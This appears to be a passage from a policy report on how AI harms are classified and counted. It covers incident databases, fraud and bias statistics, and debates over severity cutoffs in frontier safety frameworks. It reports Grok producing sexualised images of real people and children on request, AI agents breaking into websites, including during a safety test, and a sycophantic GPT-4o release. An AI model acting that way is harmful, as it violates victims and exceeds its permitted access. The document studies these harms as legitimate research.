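The military scale already has separate columns for injury, money and the environment, so a developer could add one for violations of a person. In a hypothetical version, the top class (catastrophic) would cover sexual images of a real child, the second would cover explicit images of an identifiable adult made without consent, and the third (marginal) would cover revealing but non-explicit ones. Grok's images of children would then be rated High because they were frequent and catastrophic, and its bikini pictures of adults would be rated Serious because they were frequent and marginal.

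Such a column would depend on consent, which can't be determined from the picture alone. The developer would have to infer it from the request and from whose photograph it was, or refuse all such edits of real people, as X eventually said it would. The developer would also have to decide whether to count images or victims. Conger and colleagues mention an older website, Mr. Deepfakes, which at its peak hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about eleven each. At that ratio, three million images would mean some 265,000 victims. The real number could be much higher, because Grok's users targeted ordinary people as well as celebrities, or lower if many users altered the same photographs.

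Psychological harm and violations of dignity also need to be assessed separately. A rater can roughly measure distress by asking victims or looking at medical records. But a small child who never learns of the image has no distress to report, so a scale based only on symptoms would leave her out even though the image violates her rights. Duration also matters, because copies of an image can reappear years after X deletes it.

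In 2025 Anthropic published an approach to classifying harms that covers some of this. It sorts impacts into five categories, which are physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. For each, the company considers factors such as likelihood, scale, duration and which groups are affected. Grok's images would belong in at least the psychological and autonomy categories. Dignity and children's rights are not separate categories, though staff could treat children as an affected group. Anthropic published no severity classes for the five categories and no level at which a harm would stop a release, so two people could assess a model identically in every category and still disagree about whether to launch it.

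### Whether criminal law and content rules are enough

Someone could accept all this and still argue that a catastrophe framework is the wrong place for such images. Child abuse material is illegal in any quantity, so no threshold is needed. Tools for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok, so tests of a frontier model's abilities are not very relevant. Reviewing swimsuit images would also take staff away from the more important work of watching for help with engineered epidemics.

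Most of that is right, but it depends on the other tools working in time. Criminal law mainly reaches the person who requests or shares an image, and 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample. The British and European regulators acted within weeks, but eleven months later neither had decided whether X broke the law. The reply also depends on someone inside the company having the job. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. According to an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

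The new European ban addresses part of this objection because it applies before a product reaches the market. It does for one lesser harm what a frontier framework does for weapons, without a casualty threshold. But legislators have to write a ban for each such harm, usually after it has hurt people. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are better than vigorous enforcement of the old ones.

xAI did not need to put these images in the same document as nerve agents. It needed a test before the feature launched, in which staff gave Grok photographs of adult volunteers, asked it in plain words to undress them, and counted how often it agreed. Bouchaud found that Grok carried out even bluntly worded requests, so an afternoon of this would probably have exposed the fault. Someone at xAI would then have needed the authority to hold the feature back.

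## What incident databases record below the cutoffs

Grok's images and the lawsuits over ChatGPT became widely known because journalists covered them. Researchers have collected well over a thousand other reports of harm from AI. Most of these harms are far below the companies' severity cutoffs. The collections are better evidence of which kinds of harm occur than of how often they occur.

### How three databases collect and grade cases

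The AI Incident Database is a public collection of alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Its numbering had reached incident 1828 by mid-November 2026. The editors record public allegations without judging whether each one is true (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). Volunteers send in the cases, mostly as news articles. Of the 5,866 submissions counted in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), 4,932 came from 123 named people, so what those people read affects what the database contains.

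The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate each of these incidents from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories of harm, such as physical, financial and psychological. Mylius (2025), who built the tool, explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates their severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings. In early spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's, which is a large error on a five-level scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the study.

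The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to find its entries. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then pick out incidents, in which AI has led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The monitor had about 18,935 entries in November 2026, ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. They include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and a case in which an AI model deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later got back.

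### Misuse is the largest group, and most grades are low

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the most detailed published breakdown, based on the MIT tracker's data of 10 June 2026.

| Type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors, including fraud | 567 | 38% |
| System failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 243 | 16% |
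| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% |
| Total | 1,498 | 100% |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents.

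For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents were rated 1, the lowest level, and ten were rated 5, the highest. The lowest level includes incidents with no reported direct financial harm, so not all of the 1,166 are small frauds. In *CSETv0*, an older set from the AI Incident Database, pairs of human annotators gave each incident one overall grade: 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe and 16 unclear. Of the 83 with a clear grade, 78% were negligible or minor.

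Giudici and colleagues also rank types of harm with a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. Environmental and infrastructure harms come first, and they suggest that these may deserve closer attention, though they caution that a high index doesn't by itself mean greater severity. The ranking is still misleading, because the index measures how unevenly the incidents are spread across the severity levels, regardless of which level most of them are on. If all 1,498 incidents had the same environmental rating, the index would be 0.462, and it is actually 0.461. Nearly all the environmental ratings are therefore the same, and the paper's separate measure of severity indicates that they are low. On that measure, malicious content ranks highest for direct harm, and physical harm is seventh of ten.

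### How many incidents reach a cutoff

None of the three databases publishes a count of incidents above 50 deaths or $1 billion, and the severity grades don't supply one. MIT FutureTech gave the following limits to a panel of experts forecasting AI risks. The tracker's scale is closely related but may use different limits.

| Level | Deaths | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
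| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

California's cutoff of 50 deaths falls in the middle of one level, and its $1 billion cutoff falls in the middle of another. OpenAI's cutoff of "thousands" of deaths is in the same level as a million deaths. The ten incidents with the top financial rating can't all have cost $100 billion or more, since the total would be at least $1 trillion. Either the tracker uses lower limits or the language model misjudged some cases, perhaps by counting a fall in a company's share price as a loss.

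At least one entry, from 2018, exceeds 50 deaths. It lists airline passengers and crew as the victims and has a physical harm rating of 4. It almost certainly refers to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight control software contributed to two crashes that killed 189 and 157 people. That software was a conventional program, not a frontier model. Press reports also link AI targeting systems to deadly strikes in war, but outsiders can't tell how much the software contributed, so the number of deaths is harder to establish. Outside war, there appears to be no recorded incident in which a frontier model contributed to more than 50 deaths at once, let alone thousands, or did $1 billion of damage to property.

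### Fraud, bias, bad advice, insecure code and lost privacy

Fraud has the best official figures. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $40,000 per complaint and 4% of all losses reported to the bureau. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses.

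The true figure could be higher or lower. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI said it might be an underestimate, and many victims presumably never learn that a voice or photograph was fake. But the FBI counted complaints that referred to AI, which could include scams that merely promised profits from an AI trading program. There is only one year of data, so nobody can calculate a trend. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows losses from all internet crime rising from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, but the rise began before convincing voice cloning was widely available.

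The $893 million total is below California's $1 billion cutoff, even though it combines losses from thousands of separate crimes. Individual schemes are much smaller. In one of the newest cases in the AI Incident Database, prosecutors in Taipei accused a gang of using voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of about $28 million, or roughly $1,400 each.

Official statistics on discrimination don't separate out cases involving AI. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sorts complaints by grounds such as race or age, and rejected applicants rarely know whether software ranked them. Experiments are more informative. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three models match CVs to job descriptions while varying the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85%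 of the tests. This measures a tendency in those models, but only data from employers could show how many people missed out on a job as a result.

There is no comparable official count of injuries from bad medical advice. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. When the researchers entered the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who used the same models identified one less than 35% of the time, no better than people using their usual sources. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones are better, but a capability test would have missed this problem because the models could identify the conditions and the failures arose in their conversations with people.

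For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 programming tasks. The models' code contained a known type of security flaw in 45% of cases. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws and chose tasks in which they were likely, so the share in ordinary programs is probably lower. Official figures on computer break-ins don't show whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code.

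Privacy losses are often small and accidental. In one case in the OECD monitor, an employee of South Korea's procurement service uploaded photographs of 189 officials to ChatGPT while developing an AI system. The MIT data include 112 privacy and security incidents, counted by case rather than by person affected. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, puts 2025 losses from personal data breaches at $1.3 billion but doesn't separate those that involved AI.

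### What the press leaves out and repeats

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and its definition of an incident must cover the case. If a biased credit score had a 50% chance of passing each filter and a fatal crash had a 90% chance, the crash would have a 53% chance of being in the database and the credit score less than 2%. With these invented numbers, equal counts in the database would mean that biased credit scores were actually 34 times as common as fatal crashes.

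Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where a press-based record can be checked against an official one, because companies testing them in California must report every collision. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the two for January 2019 to February 2025. The press-based AI Incident Database had at most four incidents a month, and none in 54% of months, while the official record had up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two was 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Abraham and colleagues also used each record to sort the months into phases, such as rapid expansion. The results matched in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may be because the database also included supervised Teslas and a few cars outside California, but the press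 record still did not reliably reflect the number of collisions.

Incident databases can count famous cases more than once. In March 2026, the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its editors group these reports by hand. The OECD's monitor uses software that looks for related articles within a four-day window, so it can count a later story about a lawsuit as a new event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

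News reports can make strong claims from weak incident counts. In an example from Abraham and colleagues, the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### Counts, rates and four years without a catastrophe

The AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and another 210 by mid-November. AI may have become more dangerous, more people may have used it, or volunteers may have submitted more articles. We can't tell these explanations apart from the count alone. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the volume of news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

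A real measure of use can reverse the conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American chatbot users had 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the number that went badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%. These figures are rough, because the failure rates come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests and the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They gave 59% odds that use was growing while harm per use was falling. A regulator would need the total to see how many people need protection and the rate to see whether the models are improving.

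The lack of a frontier AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence too. ChatGPT has been public for four years. If the yearly chance of a disaster above the cutoff had been 10%, the chance of seeing none in four years would still have been 66% (0.9⁴ = 0.66). With a yearly chance of 1%, it would have been 96%. Those years also mostly involved weaker models. OpenAI released its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026, so the public record for models with that ability covers about three months.

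### Heinrich's triangle

If small incidents predicted large ones, the databases could help with rare disasters as well. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, made the best-known case for such a link in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing the accidents at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion.

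Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele have objected that nobody can check Heinrich's original records, and that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. The standard example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. Workers had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and preventing slips and cuts had done nothing to stop that. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe.

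Other evidence supports the triangle. Yorio and Moore (2018) tested it on more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with more lesser injuries were more likely to have a death later. The two findings are compatible. When a rock falls in a mine, it may miss a miner, bruise him or kill him, and the difference is partly luck. Inferring the risk of large accidents from small ones works when both share a cause and chance decides how bad the outcome is. Heinrich's estimate was about "similar" accidents, but managers often forgot that condition.

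Several AI harms meet this condition. The same wrong dose might make one user sick and kill another who has weak kidneys, and the same flaw in a program might expose a hobby website or a hospital. Break-ins to real systems by AI agents are another example. Besides the Hugging Face breach, the OECD monitor includes an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website in June 2026. Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database concerns agents that tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI during a safety test. The damage depends heavily on which system the agent reaches, so a rising rate of small break-ins would be a good reason to expect a large one.

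The condition does not hold for scams and engineered epidemics. Criminals can run a romance scam with a cheap voice changer, while engineering an epidemic would require a model with expert biological knowledge and someone able to apply that knowledge in a laboratory. Stopping every scam would leave the risk of an epidemic about the same. A developer would repeat BP's mistake if it judged its biological safeguards by its low number of customer complaints.

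Even where the causes match, the databases can't be used to measure Heinrich's ratio. The human-graded set has about eight negligible incidents for every severe one, while Heinrich estimated 300 harmless accidents for every major injury. Most negligible AI incidents are probably missing from the databases because journalists don't report them, though the true ratio may be lower for AI.

The severity grades also obscure some of the most useful warnings because they reflect only the harm that occurred. An attempted break-in that does no damage would probably be rated negligible for property and infrastructure, the same as an incident that never threatened either. To use near misses as warnings, engineers would need a second grade for the worst harm the same fault could plausibly have caused.

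## The arguments for and against a severity cutoff

The case for a severity cutoff depends mostly on disasters that haven't happened, so incident records can't settle whether one makes sense. The industry made that case most fully in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025). The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and each had its own framework.

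### The Frontier Model Forum's criteria

The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features:

- The model adds risk beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already allow.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, hurting many people or costing tens of billions of dollars.
- A credible pathway leads to extreme harm. A risk can be credible even if it is unlikely.
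- The harm could be instantaneous, or irreversible once something triggers it, so developers may get too little warning to react.

These are close to OpenAI's five tests, but the dollar minimum is a tenth of OpenAI's, because "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion.

Companies disagree about what counts as an existing tool. When the report came out, Anthropic compared a new model with what was available in 2023, while Meta's comparison included other companies' latest models. A moving baseline can hide what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which each model adds a little risk and the additions compound. If 20 models in a row each raised the chance of an attack by 5%, the chance would end up about 2.65 times as high (1.05²⁰). The Forum accepts that small additions can add up to something that matters, at least when they lead to a large disaster.

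The criteria include almost nothing about likelihood beyond the requirement that a pathway be credible. The report also defends sorting risks by severity and scale as a way to allocate resources in proportion to "potential likelihood and impact", but a company can't allocate resources that way using a list that contains no likelihoods.

The report also cites a precedent, Britain's National Risk Register, which classifies an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. But "catastrophic" is only the highest of the register's impact levels, and the register includes risks below it. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials place each risk on a matrix with five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic, and five of likelihood. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National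 Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that one entry, a cyberattack on water infrastructure, has a "moderate" impact rating, which covers up to 200 deaths, and a likelihood of 5 to 25%.

The register does have its own minimum, since it lists only risks that would affect the whole country. That makes it a precedent for concentrating on serious events, but it also rates how likely those events are and includes many that are much less severe than a catastrophe.

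### How much of the harm is in the tail

The best-known argument for a cutoff is that very rare, very large disasters may account for most of the expected harm. Whether they do depends on how quickly events become rarer as they become deadlier.

Suppose an analyst sorts the fatal events that AI might cause into seven bands by death toll, from 1–9 deaths and 10–99 deaths up to 1–10 million. The events in each band are about ten times as deadly as those in the band below. If they are also ten times as rare, every band contributes the same number of expected deaths. If they are only five times as rare, each band contributes twice as much as the one below, in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The four bands that start at 1,000 deaths or more then account for 120/127, or about 94%, of expected deaths.

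| When events are ten times as deadly, they are | Share of expected deaths from events that kill 1,000 people or more |
|---|---|
| 5 times as rare | 94% |
| 10 times as rare | 57% |
| 20 times as rare | 12% |

A cutoff of 1,000 deaths could therefore cover nearly all expected deaths or hardly any. Nobody knows which row fits AI best, and incident databases can't provide the answer as long as they contain no large disaster from a frontier model.

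There is good reason to expect a heavy tail for some hazards. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, and the UK government puts the chance of another catastrophic pandemic at 5 to 25% over five years. That estimate isn't about engineered diseases, but it shows that epidemics can cause harm on a scale that a romance scam can't.

Uncertainty also tends to strengthen the argument. If a developer thinks the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, the average is about one in 2,000, because the higher estimate contributes almost all of it. In the earlier comparison of three invented hazards, the epidemic would still cause more expected deaths than bad medical advice even if it were 40 times less likely than assumed.

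*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues against limiting safety research to existential risks on the grounds that they have the highest stakes, partly because people's judgements about long-term catastrophes can be biased and poorly founded. That is a good reason not to rely on these judgements alone, but they may underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it.

A heavy tail is a strong reason to work on the largest harms first, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rest. The next million dollars of a safety budget should go where it would prevent the most harm. It might cut an expected 10,000 deaths from epidemics by 0.1%, preventing 10, or an expected 200 deaths from bad medical advice by 20%, preventing 40. These figures are invented, and the real ones could favour spending on either hazard. A company would have to examine both to find out, but under a severity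 cutoff it would examine only epidemics.

### Harm that allows no second attempt

Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers corrected the faults. Learning from accidents doesn't work for a disaster that is too large to recover from or too fast to respond to. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that such risks need prevention and forward-looking tests. It favours "if-then" rules such as capability thresholds, so that a company doesn't pay for safeguards before they are needed or improvise them too late.

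Irreversibility is a better argument than tail risk for giving some dangers a special process, because it still holds if the disaster is quite unlikely. A company can correct its mistakes with most lesser harms, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

However, companies learn from lesser harms only after users have been hurt, and a death is irreversible for the victim even if society can recover from it. If a fault kills 200 people a year and the company takes six months to notice, about 100 people die before the first correction. If nobody counts the deaths, the company may never learn of the fault.

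A harm can also be slow but permanent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people might lose control of their institutions through many small steps. It quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that such a decline could take a long time, but that "near-term choices may determine" whether it becomes inevitable. The Forum's wording allows for such a decline, because a harm need only be instantaneous or irreversible. The decline would still need a credible pathway, which is hard to show when thousands of separate decisions contribute to it.

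### Attention, agreement and other safety work

A general-purpose model can go wrong in more ways than anyone could list, so a framework has to leave some out. Meta says in its policy that it concentrates on the most urgent catastrophic outcomes "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks" (the passage appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). OpenAI gave a similar reason for its high threshold.

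Safety engineers have a similar worry. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company already planned to do. A framework with 200 hazards could easily end up like that, with staff filling in forms about minor problems such as spelling mistakes when a model becomes able to design a virus.

But Meta's reason applies to *theoretical* risks, and fraud and insecure code are not theoretical. It is also unclear how much the two kinds of work compete. They need different specialists, since biologists test a model's knowledge of pathogens and clinicians rate its replies to suicidal users. Both kinds of work do compete for money, computing power and senior managers' time, but no developer appears to have published figures showing how much. If the overlap is small, a company could add a few common harms to its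 framework without weakening its defences against epidemics.

A less discussed argument from the Frontier Model Forum is that governments generally agree about extreme risks, some of which international law already covers, while views of other AI harms may vary between cultures. Cultures do differ over political speech and nudity, but much less over whether a fatal dose of medicine, a stolen pension or a sexual image of a child is harmful. Agreement is therefore a reason to cover harms that everyone recognises, including the many that fall below a severity cutoff.

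The last part of the defence is that other safety work covers what the frameworks leave out. The Forum's report says that many developers have comprehensive policies for a broad spectrum of risks, but it gives no examples and no evidence that the policies work, and some developers may not have them. Much of the defence depends on this other work, because without it a cutoff may leave lesser harms unaddressed rather than just assign them to a different team.

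### Khlaaf and Myers West on who sets the threshold

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, reject the companies' approach altogether. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI developers have replaced the established risk thresholds of older industries with vaguer ones of their own. In those industries, a society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers must then show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays within that limit. AI companies instead test general capabilities and promise to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a figure for it.

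Established thresholds often specify a frequency directly. The safety integrity level, one example in the paper, sets how often a protective function may fail when someone needs it. The loosest of the four levels allows up to one failure in ten, and the strictest up to one in 10,000. Even the strictest level might allow more failures than people would accept if a service is large enough. If a chatbot had to respond safely to the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, one failure in 10,000 would mean 120 failures a week.

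Khlaaf and Myers West base much of their argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished two ways societies value harm. A society that emphasises individual risk counts each extra day of injury to the same person as worse than the day before, so it considers one person being disabled for a year worse than 365 people being disabled for a day each. A society that emphasises societal risk focuses on events that kill many people. Starr thought democracies use both, while autocracies and armies give too much weight to societal risk to protect themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West see the same imbalance in current AI policy.

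Starr's distinction is a reason not to add up millions of small annoyances until they outweigh a serious injury. It doesn't justify counting deaths only when they happen together, because if the measure is how badly each person suffers, 200 deaths from bad medical advice are as bad as 200 deaths in one cyberattack.

Ranking risks purely by expected harm is also open to criticism. Starr associated that method with autocracies, where decisions become "rather automatic" because nobody asks what the public thinks of different kinds of risk. The same criticism would apply to a developer that multiplied frequency by severity and simply followed the result.

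Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about weapons and military decisions, and they don't work out how a developer should treat fraud or bad advice. Bringing back an old threshold would help only if it were set at the right level. Starr once recommended that nuclear power kill no more than 100 people per million each year. For a service with a billion users, that limit would allow 100,000 deaths a year. He also proposed a much stricter design target of 0.1 deaths per million, which would allow 100 deaths a year. The hypothetical medical advice, which causes 200, would exceed that target.

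In the companies' defence, no government had set a tolerable level of risk for chatbots, so the companies didn't displace an existing threshold. Elected legislators have since set some thresholds. California also chose a severity cutoff, and its conditions exclude most common harms. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that the companies' own frameworks shaped the law. Still, letting legislators decide instead of companies doesn't guarantee that anyone will count the smaller harms.

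### Feakins and colleagues on probability and infinite harm

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins and colleagues, comes closer to addressing lesser harms. It defines risk in the standard way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and criticises safety cases for frontier AI that consider only catastrophes. These safety cases leave out sycophancy, for example, which could amplify bias or harm people psychologically.

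The paper also raises the question of when a fault becomes a hazard. If training has given a model a slightly wrong goal, does that count as a hazard only once the model could do billions of dollars of damage, or once someone can foresee a certain number of deaths? "If so, who decides?" the paper continues. Engineers in older industries would record the fault as soon as it could hurt someone, and then use its severity and probability to decide what to do about it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a goal from conventional safety planning. A developer with that goal would have to address any single fault that could kill someone, even if it could not kill a thousand people.

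Feakins and colleagues don't say how to rank a common small harm against a rare disaster, though, and their own worked example is about catastrophe. It begins with the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" and examines two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and models that hide their real aims. In another illustration, a developer trains a model on human feedback so that it refuses to help with weapons. This may make the model more sycophantic, and the person responsible may choose to accept more of a common harm in order to reduce a rare one. That may be a good trade, and the method at least identifies who is responsible for it.

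The paper also identifies a problem with multiplying probability by severity. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, then any chance of it above zero gives an infinite risk:

one in ten × infinity = one in a trillion × infinity

The two risks come out equal, and both outrank every other harm, however common. Feakins and colleagues suggest ALARP, the British rule that a company must keep reducing a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This gives engineers a practical place to stop, but no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so someone still has to put a finite value on the loss.

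Giving extinction a finite value makes it possible again to compare it with lesser harms. If extinction means eight billion deaths, a one in a million chance each year comes to 8,000 expected deaths, far more than the 200 from bad medical advice. A one in a billion chance comes to eight, far fewer than 200. Counting the people who would have lived later makes the expected loss much larger, but engineering can't settle whether to count them.

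Developers can reply to the demand for probabilities that the probability of a disaster that has never happened is a guess, and a company that wants to release its model will be tempted to guess low. A rule based only on severity and capability is harder to evade. This is probably the best practical reason for leaving likelihood out of a framework, but it doesn't apply to common harms, because staff can count how often those happen, and a low guess would soon look wrong.

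### Kasirzadeh on definitions and measurement

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification in the first version of Anthropic's policy for setting the cutoff at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, rather than at, say, 10,000 or 100,000 deaths. She argued that whoever chooses the number has power over how society values human life, and that a developer might push for a higher number to escape stricter rules. She proposed that international working groups of ethicists, economists and AI researchers, among others, should set the figures and explain them.

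She also objected to the requirement that one model cause the harm directly. Several models might each stay below a threshold but exceed it together. If ten companies' chatbots each contributed to 600 deaths a year, the total would be 6,000, but a company looking only at its own product would count fewer than 1,000.

A defender could answer that the exact figure makes little difference in practice, so making it more precise would achieve little. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets its cutoff for deaths about 40 times lower than its Preparedness Framework does, yet the two documents have nearly the same capability thresholds for cyberattacks. This argument works for dangers a framework already covers, but the figure matters more when a company decides which dangers to cover, as it probably did when OpenAI removed persuasion. Anthropic has since dropped its figures, so they can no longer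 be criticized as arbitrary, but Kasirzadeh now has even less to measure.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

The other criticism is that catastrophes can build up from smaller harms. The philosopher Toby Ord excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum" from his definition of a catastrophe, much as California's law excludes separate incidents. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and also describes an accumulative view, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

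Her main example is a scenario set in 2040. AI-made falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals exploit insecure household devices, and surveillance has destroyed much of people's trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to cooperate and drift into war.

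Any frontier safety framework would cover the cyberattack, but not the years of damage that made it so destructive. If society is fragile enough, an ordinary flood or financial crisis might have the same effect. A company could therefore prevent every disaster its framework covers and still help cause another.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulating damage is too complex to track. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that regulators could monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do for risks to the banking system. This is a reasonable research programme, but it doesn't yet give developers anything to test. She leaves open the level at which accumulated damage becomes critical, so nobody could use her account to show that a particular model should be held back.

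Jedlička (2026) raises a more serious objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which is that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse, while real societies notice damage, organise and push back. Events of the past year partly support him. After Grok generated sexualised images, X restricted the feature within two weeks and the EU banned such tools within the year.

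A small calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose AI does ten units of damage to public trust every month, and society repairs 8% of the accumulated damage in the same time. The total rises until repair matches new damage:

10 ÷ 0.08 = 125 units

If collapse begins at 200 units, it never happens. But suppose the damage also makes repair harder, because people stop believing the courts and newspapers that would normally expose it. If repair falls to 4% a month, the total rises toward 250 units, and starting from zero it passes 200 in a little over three years. The units are imaginary, but the outcome depends on whether AI weakens society's ability to repair itself. Kasirzadeh expects that it will. She allows for temporary recoveries, so Jedlička's description of her scenario is slightly unfair, but she doesn't show that the recoveries would fail.

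Jedlička expects that people's reactions could themselves cause sudden breaks, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. He thinks these breaks might come before AI is powerful enough to do the damage directly.

The accumulative view also supports covering only some lesser harms, because it makes small harms important as causes of a large one. Manipulation and insecure code plausibly weaken institutions, but two hundred deaths from wrong doses probably don't. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk could contribute to an existential one. Someone who thinks a preventable death matters in itself doesn't need her argument to count those deaths.

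The UK government has already tried to connect the two kinds of harm. It treats the gradual effects of AI as a "chronic risk", which it assesses by a different method and in a separate document from the sudden emergencies in its National Risk Register. But the officials responsible for each emergency in the Register must show how chronic risks could make it worse. A developer could do the same without putting every small harm into its framework. The team working on cyberattacks, for instance, would have to report how much insecure code the company's models were adding to systems an attacker might target.

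### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts, even if nobody has the facts yet.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| How heavy is the tail for a particular hazard? | Experiments on how much a model helps an attacker, counts of near misses, and experts' forecasts checked against later events |
| Do other processes deal with lesser harms? | Records of which tests could delay a launch, and how often they did |
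| Does work on common harms weaken the defence against disasters? | Staff time and spending on each type of risk |
| Does society repair damage as fast as AI causes it? | Repeated measurements of fraud losses, break-ins and public trust |

Developers already have most of the information needed for the middle two rows. A company would strengthen its case more by publishing how many launches it had delayed over bad advice or bias than by making another general statement about its other policies. Estimates of rare, extreme harms will stay uncertain for longer, perhaps permanently, because only the disasters themselves would be conclusive evidence. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies seemed to have no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, so even with perfect estimates, they would have had nothing to compare them with.

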